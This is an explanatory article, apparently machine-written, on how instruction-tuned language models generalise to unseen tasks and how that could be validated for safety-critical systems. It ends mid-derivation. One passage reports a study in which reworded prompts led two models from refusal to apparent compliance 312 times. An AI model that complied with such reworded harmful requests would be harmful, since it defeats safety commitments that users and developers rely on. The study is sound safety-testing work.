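# Zero-shot generalisation of instruction-tuned language models, and how it is validated for safety-critical use

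## What is instruction tuning, and what counts as an unseen task?

Instruction tuning is further training for a language model that has already learned to continue text. Developers train the model on many different tasks, each written as an instruction with a desired response. They hope that a model trained on enough instructions will also carry out ones it was not trained on. Researchers established the method in a series of papers from 2021 onwards, and most chat assistants in use today went through some form of it.

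The same breadth appeals to developers of safety-critical systems. A car or a hospital pump will eventually face a situation its designers did not list, and a model that can handle new tasks might handle that situation too. Whether it would, and how anyone could show this beforehand, depends a good deal on what "new" means, and researchers have used the word for several different things.

### From text prediction to instructions

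A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from a model with 137 billion adjustable parameters, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Such a model has learned a lot about language but does not reliably do what a prompt asks. When they gave it the sentence "The dog runs" and asked for a French translation, it continued in English with "The dog runs after the cat".

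The team then turned 62 existing research datasets into instructions. One of them, IMDB, contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. To convert it, a person writes a template like "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", a program inserts each review, and the label becomes the desired response. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for every dataset, including up to three that reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement on one. The datasets also covered translation, summarisation, question answering and other tasks. The team trained the model on all of them together and named the result FLAN.

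The training objective barely changes from pretraining. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, give it as

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log p_θ(tᵢⱼ | sᵢ, tᵢ,<ⱼ)

where sᵢ is the instruction and input of example i, tᵢⱼ is the j-th token of the desired response, tᵢ,<ⱼ stands for the response tokens before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters. This is still next-token prediction. The only difference is that the sum runs over the response alone, so training does not push the model to predict the instruction.

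A task mixture is the set of training tasks and the share of training examples each receives. These shares need deliberate balancing. In the mixture for T0, a model that appeared within weeks of FLAN, dataset sizes differed by two orders of magnitude, so sampling in proportion to size would have let the largest datasets dominate. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, therefore treated any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as if it had 500,000 divided by the number of its templates. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and gave no extra sampling weight for examples beyond 3,000.

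Suppose the training mixture contains sentiment, translation and much else, but nothing on entailment, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. A tester gives the model a transcript in which someone describes riding an exercise bike and ends, "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The tester then instructs the model to decide whether we can conclude that "she really enjoys it", answering yes, no or impossible to say. The right answer is no. A model that answers from the instruction alone, with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on entailment, is doing the task zero-shot. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the same test would be few-shot.

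Researchers have used "zero-shot" more loosely than that definition suggests. In older work, it meant sorting items into categories absent from the training data. Wei and colleagues also corresponded with the developers of GPT-3, an earlier and larger model without instruction tuning. They learned that some of its published "zero-shot" scores on two reading datasets came from prompts that included example questions and answers about the same passage.

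### What "unseen" can mean

In the least demanding sense, "unseen" means a new item from a known dataset, as when a model is trained on some of the IMDB reviews and tested on the others. A random split makes the two sets exchangeable, meaning that the order of cases carries no information and past cases are a fair sample of the next. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) describes this as the standard test for decades. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. The review also gathers many cases in which models with excellent scores failed on slightly different data. For instance, some models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another did well using only the second statement, because negative words in it often indicated a contradiction.

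A harder test uses a new dataset for a known task, such as restaurant reviews after training on film reviews. Hupkes and colleagues write the distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). Moving from films to restaurants changes p(x), the kind of text the model receives, while p(y | x), the rule that links a text to its correct label, stays roughly the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It is the mildest form of distribution shift, but it still breaks the guarantee of exchangeability.

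The wording of an instruction can also be new while the task and data stay the same. Few people would call that a new task, but a model may behave as though it were one. Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 on one entailment task using ten phrasings of the instruction. It scored 58.8% with the phrasing its developers had published and a median of about 53% with the other nine, where guessing gives 50%. A result obtained with one phrasing may therefore not hold for others, which matters if operators will write their own instructions.

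Most papers on instruction tuning use "unseen task" to mean a new type of task, and FLAN defines this strictly. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. They count a dataset as unseen only if instruction tuning included no dataset from any cluster it belongs to, whereas earlier work excluded only the dataset itself. This required training a separate model for each held-out cluster, such as one without any entailment datasets to test entailment. Where two clusters seemed too similar, they held out both. When testing entailment, for example, they also removed paraphrase detection, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

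The rule is only as strict as the sorting of tasks into clusters. Wei and colleagues concede that this sorting involves some subjectivity, and Webson and colleagues write that "NLP task categorization is fuzzy". The two teams drew the boundary around entailment in different places. Webson's team kept paraphrase data in T0's training mixture because a paraphrase must hold in both directions and entailment in only one, and because training on paraphrases first had hurt an entailment model in earlier experiments. But they held out sentence completion as possibly too similar to entailment. They also acknowledge that "question answering" is so broad that some of their training questions may in effect have been entailment questions, and that checking every dataset was impractical.

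Researchers do not even count tasks the same way. T0's 62 datasets make up 12 tasks, whereas Iyer and colleagues use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably and count 1,991 in a pool built from eight collections. Those collections' own counts add up to 2,207, the figure Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) give in a timeline in *The Flan Collection*. They warn that the definition of a task varies from work to work and does not reduce to one scheme. A claim that a model "generalises to unseen tasks" therefore needs to include the list of tasks.

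FLAN's rule also covers only the instruction-tuning data. As Hupkes and colleagues point out, the pretraining corpus remains uncontrolled in experiments of this kind. Many websites are lists of trivia questions with answers, which are in effect training data for question answering. An outsider cannot apply the rule to a commercial model whose developer publishes neither the corpus nor the task mixture.

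Generalising to a new professional domain is a further step, and the early experiments provide little evidence about it. Hupkes and colleagues find no precise definition of a domain, but loosely it is a body of text with its own topics and style, such as biomedical papers or telephone calls. Webson and colleagues left out datasets that required special domain knowledge, such as biomedicine. A change of domain can also change p(y | x). In ordinary English, "the line is safe" is a vague reassurance, but at a chemical plant it may mean that someone has completed a particular isolation procedure, so the correct inference is different.

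In the most demanding sense, an unseen task is one that nobody foresaw, and no benchmark contains one. A held-out task is new to the model, but the testers chose it, wrote its instruction and knew the right answers. The closest example in the early work is BIG-bench, a collection of tasks that many researchers wrote to probe novel skills. Webson and colleagues tested T0 on 14 of them, but people had thought of these tasks too. Good results on them support an argument by analogy that a model which handled many tasks new to it may also handle tasks new to us. That could well be right, but it is not a statistical inference, because there is no reason to treat the cases people thought of as a fair sample of the ones they missed.

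### The vocabulary of safety

The entailment task can be described in safety engineering terms. Suppose a refinery uses a model to read shift logs. Before a fitter opens a pipe, the model judges whether the log implies that the pipe is empty and isolated.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to injury, in this case a fitter about to open a pipe that is still under pressure. The model fails dangerously when it answers "yes" and the log does not support that answer. The failure rate is how often this happens, and it must be stated either per judgement or per hour of operation. A model that answers once a week and one that answers every second can have the same failure rate per judgement, but their hourly rates would then differ by a factor of about 600,000.

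Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. If the specification allows "yes" only where the log records both a closed valve and a zero pressure reading, testers can compare the model's answers with that rule. Validation checks whether the system is fit for its real use. The model could pass verification without error and still fail validation, for example because crews write up the log hours late and the pipe has refilled in the meantime.

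Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an assessor, that a system meets stated requirements. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on monitoring autonomous systems, cites two standards used for certification, ISO 26262 for the functional safety of cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. Both require structured evidence of safety and traceability, which means being able to follow each requirement through to the design and the tests.

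Machine-learning researchers use "certification" in a different sense. *Lumos* (2025), which introduces a programming language for writing specifications of language-model systems, uses the word for a statistical guarantee obtained by sampling inputs and observing outputs. "Statistical certificate" is a clearer name for this guarantee, which bounds the failure rate with stated confidence over a stated distribution of inputs. It may be useful evidence for a regulator, but it does not mean that any regulator has approved the system.

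### Why the two halves pull apart

Certification normally concerns a specified function. Instruction-tuned models are attractive because they do things that nobody specified, and the two are hard to reconcile.

The conflict is manageable if the model only answers the refinery's log question. Engineers can write the requirement, collect real logs and measure how often the model is wrong. Because the model works zero-shot, they don't need to gather training data, but they still need to gather test data. The conflict is harder to manage when an operator asks the same model something else, such as whether a handwritten permit contradicts the log. The model will answer, quite possibly well, but engineers have no requirement to test the answer against and no agreed definition of a failure.

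A specification for a general model such as "carry out the instruction correctly" can't be tested until the instruction is known, so it doesn't help a tester choose cases or an assessor tell which errors are dangerous. A model that succeeds on hard tasks may also fail on easy ones. FLAN outperformed its untuned counterpart on most of the tasks in its evaluation, but Wei and colleagues report that it failed to return the second word of a sentence, and that when they asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question.

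Incomplete specifications predate language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), on machines whose controllers include learned components, describes a "specification bottleneck" that arises because safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and expectations that people never wrote down. General-purpose models widen the gap. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by treating developers' published safety claims as the specification. The study identified 56 safety claims in the system cards (safety documents) for two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompts could test 29 of these claims, but the study's 97 benchmark prompts tested only 17, or 30% of the total. Both models refused more than 95% of those prompts in their original wording. Altered versions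 then produced 312 apparent switches from refusal to compliance, which automated classifiers flagged and people still need to confirm. The coverage figure does not depend on these switches, and it is a bigger problem for anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence that a product does what its documentation promises.

### Running component or engineering tool

How much of this matters depends on how the model is used. The refinery's log reader is a component of the live system, and its answer directly informs a decision about a pipe. The speed of such a component can affect safety, and *Watchdogs and Oracles* notes that calls to a large model may take longer than a real-time monitor can allow.

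A model can also help engineers write the system without running inside it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that large models draft requirements from natural-language documents, and that consistency checks and human reviewers then accept or reject the drafts. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses a model to review assurance cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that manufacturers in fields such as nuclear power and healthcare submit to regulators. It describes keeping a human in the loop as crucial.

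An engineering tool's mistake can hurt someone only if it gets past reviewers and tests, so industrial rules approve tools on different terms from running components. But if a tool omits a requirement and the reviewer doesn't notice, engineers may build neither a test nor a runtime monitor for it, and every copy of the product will have the same gap. The same model can also serve as both a tool and a running component, and an assessor would have to judge the two uses separately even if the parameters were identical. For example, *Watchdogs and Oracles* suggests using language models to turn informal requirements into executable monitors, which is engineering work, and also to help forecast trouble while the system is running.

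## Does training on many tasks improve performance on held-out tasks?

Instruction tuning can help with unforeseen cases only if its benefits reach tasks outside the training mixture. Researchers test this by comparing a tuned model with its untuned counterpart on types of task they kept out of training. Experiments between 2021 and 2023 found that the tuned model usually did better, but a model trained on the test task itself usually stayed well ahead of the instruction-tuned one.

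### The first experiments

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues tuned a separate copy of their 137-billion-parameter model for each held-out cluster. Tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining. They compared each copy with the untuned model and with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also beat GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt.

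Those counts use the best of up to ten wordings for each dataset, which the team chose using labelled examples of the task. An operator with a new task wouldn't have any labelled examples, so the average over all wordings is a better guide to the performance they would get. The table uses that average for FLAN. Scores are percentages correct, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

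| Held-out dataset | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 (entailment) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 57.4 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 89.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 45.6 |

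On trivia, sentiment and translation, the untuned model did about as well as FLAN once it had a few examples in the prompt. It could already do these tasks, and tuning mostly removed the need for examples. On ANLI and StoryCloze, examples helped the untuned model little or not at all, and FLAN still beat it by more than eight points. The zero-shot comparison also somewhat overstates FLAN's advantage, because Wei's team tested the untuned model with prompts that GPT-3's developers had written for GPT-3 and did not try to improve them.

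A model can improve on a held-out task and still be far from usable. On SNLI and MNLI, two large datasets for entailment (the task the refinery's log reader performs), FLAN averaged 43.0% and about 51%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and models trained on the task scored above 91%. A paper could therefore truthfully report "improved zero-shot performance on unseen tasks" for a model that got about half the answers wrong. These scores are from a 2021 model and are weak evidence about current ones.

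T0 was a cleaner test in some respects. Sanh, Webson and colleagues started from T5, an 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the response. They kept four types of task out of a single training run: entailment, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word applies). They gave the untuned model the same prompts as T0 and reported the median score over all prompts, without choosing among them.

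T0 beat its untuned counterpart on all 11 held-out datasets, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of them with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The comparison with GPT-3 probably understates T0's advantage, because GPT-3's developers had published a result for only one prompt per dataset, and Sanh's team suspected that this was the best prompt the developers had found. On 13 of the 14 BIG-bench tasks, at least one version of T0 beat every untuned model that the benchmark's maintainers had tested.

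### The gap to supervised training

The two early experiments held out only a few types of task. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with instructions from 88 contributors. They kept 12 types for testing, which gave 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages. They also removed any training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 English training tasks.

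In this test the model had to write its own answers, whereas in most earlier tests it chose from a list. The team scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on the English tasks, compared with 30.2 for the untuned T5 and 52.1 for InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback.

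The team also estimated a ceiling of 74.3 by training a model of the same size on 1,000 examples of each test task. Training on other tasks therefore closed about 72% of the gap between the untuned model and the supervised one. Results in other languages were much weaker. The multilingual version scored 66.1 against a ceiling of 94.0, while a program that copied the answer from an example in the prompt scored 50.3. Tuning closed about 36% of the gap between that program and the ceiling.

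These headline scores are not strictly zero-shot, because each prompt contained two worked examples as well as a definition of the task. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained and tested a 3-billion-parameter model with the definition alone. It scored 45.0, compared with 54.3 when both training and test prompts also contained two examples. Performance with instructions alone is therefore likely to be closer to the lower figure.

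Word overlap is also a crude measure of correctness. A model that copies its input can score well on grammar correction, because most of the words should stay the same. The team therefore asked people to compare answers, and these raters judged Tk-Instruct's at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases. This supports the ranking of the models, but it does not show how serious the shortcomings were in the other 23%, which a hazard analysis would need.

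T0 scored 32.3 on this benchmark, only about two points above the untuned T5, although it had beaten that model throughout its own evaluation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style of their instructions was too different from the prompts T0 was trained on. The two-example format was also new to T0. T0's success on new types of task therefore seems to have depended on instructions that resembled its training prompts.

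### What produces the gain

An instruction-tuned model has trained for longer than an untuned one, and its extra training includes labelled answers, many kinds of task, and instructions. Researchers separate the effects of these differences with ablations, which are experiments that remove or vary one factor and keep the others fixed.

Wei and colleagues first removed the instructions from the training data. They trained one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." They trained another with a label before each input giving only the task and dataset. FLAN averaged 55.2 across four held-out clusters. The model without labels averaged 37.3, but it was at a disadvantage because the test included instructions and its training had not. The labelled model averaged 47.0 when it was also tested with labels, which is a fairer comparison because the format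 stayed the same. About eight points of FLAN's average therefore came from phrasing the tasks as instructions.

The labelled model beat FLAN on entailment, 60.2 to 56.2. The team attributes most of this gap to a single dataset with only 56 test examples, on which the same model's score can vary widely.

They then held out entailment, trivia-style question answering and commonsense reasoning, and added the other seven clusters to the training mixture one at a time, starting with the largest. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off by the seventh. Because they always added the clusters in order of size, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Increasing the number of datasets in each cluster from one to four also raised the held-out average by almost 10%.

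Training with more prompt wordings per dataset clearly helped T0 but made almost no difference to FLAN. Sanh and colleagues found that training with an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset, rather than one, raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between test prompts on 7. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as asking for a question that fits a given answer, raised the median on 9 datasets and narrowed the spread on 8.

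The T0 researchers suggest that their prompts varied more in length and style than FLAN's. In one prompt, the user claims to be a Quora administrator and asks whether two posts can be merged because they ask the same thing. Training on more datasets did less to reduce the model's sensitivity to prompt wording. When the researchers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, the median score across prompts rose on all five datasets they checked, but the spread narrowed on only one.

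The most detailed curve comes from the Flan Collection, a later and much larger mixture. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full set of about 1,800. Every subset included the same eight tasks, which the team used to measure performance on trained tasks. They measured performance on held-out tasks with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

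The MMLU score rose log-linearly, which means roughly

score ≈ a + b log₂ n

where n is the number of training tasks and a and b are constants for a given model. Each doubling of n adds the same b points. Going from 900 tasks to 1,800 therefore gains about as much as going from 8 to 16, although it requires 900 more tasks instead of 8. Wang and colleagues found the same shape on their benchmark. They also found that about 64 examples per task were enough, after which more examples of the same tasks added almost nothing.

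Performance on the trained tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. The held-out score kept rising long after that peak, so a developer who tracked only the trained tasks would have stopped adding tasks too early. The number of tasks may not itself have caused the held-out gains, since a larger random sample is also more varied. In the same study, a T5 model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 35.6 on MMLU, while one tuned on the 62 datasets of the original FLAN scored 41.4.

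Longpre and colleagues also removed individual parts of their training recipe, using a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 50.3 on MMLU with no examples in the prompt. Removing input inversion, which gives the model an answer and asks for the question, lowered the MMLU score most, to 41.7, but left the average on the trained tasks unchanged at 73.8. When the task mixture was not balanced, the MMLU score fell to 45.4 and the trained-task average to 71.2. Removing the training prompts that contained worked examples lowered the MMLU score by three points, even though the test prompts contained none.

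"Held-out" has a weaker meaning here than it did for FLAN. The Flan Collection left MMLU out of the training mixture but included plenty of other question-answering data, so MMLU was a new benchmark rather than a new type of task. These ablations are quite informative about how to build a training mixture, but FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions are better evidence that tuning generalises to unfamiliar types of task.

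### Tasks that did not benefit

FLAN's gains did not extend to every task. Wei and colleagues tested it on seven commonsense and coreference tasks that take the form of an unfinished sentence or passage, and it beat its untuned counterpart on only three. Most of the losses were small. Instruction tuning lowered the score from 57.0 to 56.4 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and from 68.3 to 67.3 on the pronoun test Winogrande.

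They conclude that tuning is not useful when the task is the one the model already learned in pretraining. An instruction to continue the text adds no information. T0's results partly support this explanation. HellaSwag and Winogrande were also the two datasets on which it failed to match GPT-3. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts, T0's median on HellaSwag rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, but its score on Winogrande barely changed. So the instructions were lowering T0's score on HellaSwag, but its poor result on Winogrande had some other cause.

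### Did the small-model result survive?

FLAN's other negative result was that instruction tuning made smaller models worse on held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues repeated the held-out test with models of five sizes. Tuning clearly helped the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened the performance of those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity and left none for generalisation, whereas a large model had enough left to learn how to follow instructions.

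This result matters for safety-critical equipment because a model that runs inside a vehicle or a medical device may well have fewer than 8 billion parameters. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents the result, along with the capacity explanation, in its account of instruction tuning.

Later experiments show that instruction tuning does not always hurt small models on held-out tasks. Sanh and colleagues found that it improved a 3-billion-parameter T5. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the still smaller T5-Large scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, compared with 30.2 for the untuned 11-billion-parameter version. The Flan Collection also casts doubt on the idea that 40 tasks fill a small model's capacity, because held-out performance kept rising for every size of T5 except the smallest as the number of tasks grew to 1,800. Limited capacity may still explain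 why smaller models lost more on the trained tasks as the mixture grew.

All of these successes used T5. FLAN, like GPT-3, is a decoder-only model, a single network that reads and writes from left to right. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may be due to this difference and to T5's pretraining, in which it learned to fill in missing words. Another possible reason is that their prompts were more varied.

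*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) adapted three decoder-only models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to medical tasks in Italian and tested them zero-shot on six datasets left out of training. Adaptation improved performance on these datasets, but by much less than on the training datasets. The adapted models still performed worse than a 32-billion-parameter model given four examples and no adaptation. Two of the three starting models were explicitly instruction-tuned versions, so the study mainly shows what further specialised training can add.

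*CLASS-IT* (2025) used much smaller models, trained on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on the test task, but it produced no comparable gain in zero-shot tests. Those tests covered grammar and factual knowledge, which conversational instructions were unlikely to improve.

Instruction tuning can therefore work in models with fewer than eight billion parameters. It may still fail for a particular small model and mixture, so a developer would need to test that combination. None of these studies repeats FLAN's experiment with only the architecture or only the prompts changed, so we still don't know why its small models got worse.

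### Instructions at pretraining scale

In the early experiments, models were pretrained first and then trained briefly on instructions. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) used instructions and answers for all of training. The earlier T0 project used 62 datasets, while the *FineInstructions* collection contains about 18 million instruction templates and more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers.

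The team began with about 21.5 million queries that people had written to chat assistants, search engines and online forums, along with some existing instruction datasets. They filtered these, and a small language model then replaced the specific parts of each query with blanks to produce templates, such as a request to compare two named things. A search system matched each pretraining document with templates that the document could both fill and answer. A second model filled the blanks and assembled an answer, at least 80% of which had to come directly from the document. A third model graded each completed query and its answer, and discarded any pair scoring below 4 out of 5.

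Patel and colleagues then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the original documents and some on the same number of tokens of instructions made from them. The main test was MixEval, which draws questions from existing benchmarks, including TriviaQA and MMLU. With 23 billion training tokens, the instruction-trained model scored 31.7% and the document-trained model scored 17.8%. With 300 billion tokens and a different set of documents, the scores were 33.0% and 24.0%, and the best rival method for making synthetic data reached 27.1%. On AlpacaEval, which uses open-ended requests, a judge model chose the instruction-trained model's answers over the document-trained model's in 63.6% of comparisons with 300 billion training tokens.

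These results also count against the idea that small models can't benefit from instructions, but they are weaker evidence about performance on new tasks. The team removed queries and pairs that shared word sequences with common benchmarks, but did not hold out any type of task from training. About half of the instructions came from a collection of search-engine questions and another 27% from Reddit questions, and MixEval also consists largely of questions. In FLAN's terms, this evaluation tests the models on new items and new datasets.

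The baseline models also had no instruction tuning after their training on ordinary documents, though a developer would normally add it. The experiment shows that, for a fixed training budget, training on instructions works better than training on raw text alone. How much of that advantage would remain if the baseline models were then instruction-tuned is still unknown.

### Why such tests are rare for frontier models

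FLAN's design is hard to apply to current models, and outsiders can't apply it without the training data. When Wang and colleagues compared their model with InstructGPT in 2022, they could not tell whether InstructGPT's training data overlapped with their test tasks, because OpenAI had not released it. Longpre and colleagues warned soon afterwards that leading research increasingly relied on data that others could not inspect.

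A developer does have the data, but would need to train additional models. Each of FLAN's tuning runs took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, which was feasible because all the runs started from the same pretrained model. A developer that mixes instructions into pretraining, as FineInstructions does, would have to find the withheld type of task among a billion pairs and pretrain again without it. It would also have to sort millions of templates into types, which would be difficult, since researchers disagreed on how to sort just 62 datasets.

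A company that sells a general assistant also has little commercial reason to hold tasks out of training, because doing so could make the assistant worse at them. T0 illustrates the incentive to train on more tasks on a small scale. Sanh and colleagues trained two further versions on more datasets, including many they had first reserved for testing, and in most cases these did better on BIG-bench. The final version, T0++, had only entailment and the BIG-bench tasks left as held-out tests.

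Each of FLAN's held-out scores came from a copy of the model trained without the cluster of tasks being tested, but a developer would normally ship a model trained on all the clusters. The score is therefore evidence about the training method, and an assessor who wants to apply it to the shipped model has to assume that the extra training did no harm.

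## Is it the number of tasks that matters, or which tasks?

Scores in the Flan Collection rise as training tasks are added, but the cause could be the number of tasks, their greater variety, or a few tasks that happen to help. To separate these explanations, researchers have to control the tasks, which is hard with datasets collected for other purposes. One team therefore used a toy task with a practically unlimited supply of instructions, and another generated eight types of task from a single set of scientific papers.

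### Rewriting strings

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, treated each instruction as a rule for editing a string of letters. The model receives a rule x → y and a string, and must replace the first occurrence of x with y. For example, given the rule aa → bac and the string caaba, the model should output cbacba.

The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on a million examples each. They varied the number of rules but not the total number of examples, so a model trained on 100 rules got 10,000 examples of each, and one trained on 10,000 rules got 100 of each. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, however many examples of each rule they were given. Models trained on 1,000 or more always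 did, with a sharp change at around 400.

A model trained on few rules can probably learn a separate response to each one, and more examples only refine those responses. Learning the general operation of finding and replacing may be easier when there are many rules. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments measured accuracy and did not examine the models' internal workings.

In a second version of the task, x was sometimes missing from the string and the model had to return the string unchanged. Models trained on too few rules returned every string unchanged. This was correct whenever the rule did not apply, so a test with many such cases would have hidden the failure. Zhang's team saw the same behaviour when they trained Llama 2, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, to replace a word and then encrypt the replacement with a simple cipher. When trained on few instructions,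 it solved only the cases that needed no change.

The training strings had to vary too. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested models on strings containing x between 1 and 20 times. A model trained on 1,000 rules, with strings that each contained x once, scored 41%. The score rose to 94% when the training strings contained x 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. With 500 rules, the same change raised the score from 0% to 62%, but with 200 rules every model scored zero.

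### Many rules of one narrow kind

Training on many rules was not enough if they all followed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained models on rules built from repeated letters, such as aaabbb → bbbccc, where each letter appears at least three times in a row. These models could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy was zero when letters repeated fewer than three times or followed no pattern.

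The researchers call this overfitting to the pattern. A model trained only on rules like aaabbb → bbbccc could find the right place in a string by looking for runs of identical letters, without comparing the string with x letter by letter. The same shortcut works for every additional rule of this kind, so adding thousands of them does nothing to discourage it. The shortcut fails on a rule like cat → dog, which has no such runs.

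Models trained on either of two other narrow families, one that repeated a whole pattern (abcabc) and one that mirrored it (abccba), failed in the same way. So did models trained on both repeated letters and repeated patterns. Models trained on all three families failed to generalise to unpatterned rules when given 500 training rules, but reached high accuracy with 5,000. The experiments do not explain why adding the third family made the difference, since a model could in principle have learned three shortcuts instead.

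Work on sentences has found something similar. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as the object of a sentence, but the test used them as the subject. Test accuracy was 2.1%. It was 1.7% after adding 60% more training sentences with the same structures but different words.

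New structures did help, but their effect depended on where they appeared in the sentence. In a preliminary experiment with the original formula notation, accuracy was zero. It rose to 32% when Moisio and colleagues added phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects, though results varied widely between training runs. It was only 0.2% when they added the phrases just as subjects. They suggest that a model has to see the new phrases in the same positions as familiar ones to infer that the two are interchangeable.

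### Variety in real instruction data

Real instructions differ in more ways than strings do, and many of them already appear in a model's pretraining data. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested whether variety still helps under those conditions. They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter programming model on 20,000 coding exercises, then replaced some of the exercises with general instructions from the Alpaca collection. They measured the average share of problems solved on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, and on extended versions of both.

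A model trained only on coding exercises scored 64.2%. Replacing 2,000 of the exercises with general instructions raised the score to 67.1%, even though the model was trained on less code. Replacing 5,000 raised it to only 64.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came on HumanEval and its extension, while the MBPP score barely changed.

Training on the 20,000-example mixture also beat training on 75,000 coding exercises, which scored 66.4%. The difference may not be due to the data alone, because the larger runs updated all of the model's parameters, while the smaller runs updated only a small set of added ones.

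To train a general-purpose model, Zhang and colleagues started with UltraInteract, a set of difficult problems in maths, coding and logic. Training on 20,000 of these problems gave an average score of 39.1 across a range of benchmarks, and training on 80,000 gave only 41.7. Training on a mixture of 10,000 UltraInteract problems and 10,000 examples from OpenOrca, a broader collection, gave 44.9. Much of this gain came from one benchmark of precise instruction-following, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. The average over the other benchmarks rose by less than two points.

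The choice of broad collection also mattered. In mixtures of 60,000 examples, replacing 20,000 UltraInteract problems with OpenOrca examples raised the overall average from 40.4 to 45.6. Replacing them with Alpaca examples raised it only to 40.6, and the average excluding the instruction-following benchmark fell by 2.6 points. Both collections cover many kinds of instruction, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference.

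### Measuring each task's effect

Training a model on one task can improve or worsen its performance on another, an effect called transfer. In the September preprint *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) set out to measure transfer separately for every pair of tasks. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of task. Four were closed formats such as multiple choice. The others asked for definitions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, and answers to multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence.

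Each run trained a model on exactly 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen task types, and tested it on types left out of training. The study includes 751 such runs on six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All the tasks came from the same papers, so their subject matter differed much less than it would across separately collected datasets.

Siboni and Rostami call a training task a source and the held-out task a target, and describe the results with an additive model:

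y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ_S β_S→T z_S + ε

Here y_T(M) is the accuracy on target T after training on the set of sources M. The indicator z_S is 1 if source S is in M and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β_S→T is the change in accuracy on T from adding S, μ_T is a constant for each target, and ε is the residual. When the total number of training examples is fixed, adding a source leaves fewer examples from the others, and β includes the effect of that reduction.

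### Why a rising curve can't settle the question

Suppose that a larger mixture helps by γ points per source, regardless of which sources it contains. The size of the mixture is the number of sources present, so

d = Σ_S z_S

and the model gains a term γd. Now choose any number c, raise every β by c and lower γ by c. Since Σ_S c z_S = cd, the prediction becomes

μ + Σ_S (β_S + c) z_S + (γ − c)d = μ + Σ_S β_S z_S + cd + γd − cd = μ + Σ_S β_S z_S + γd

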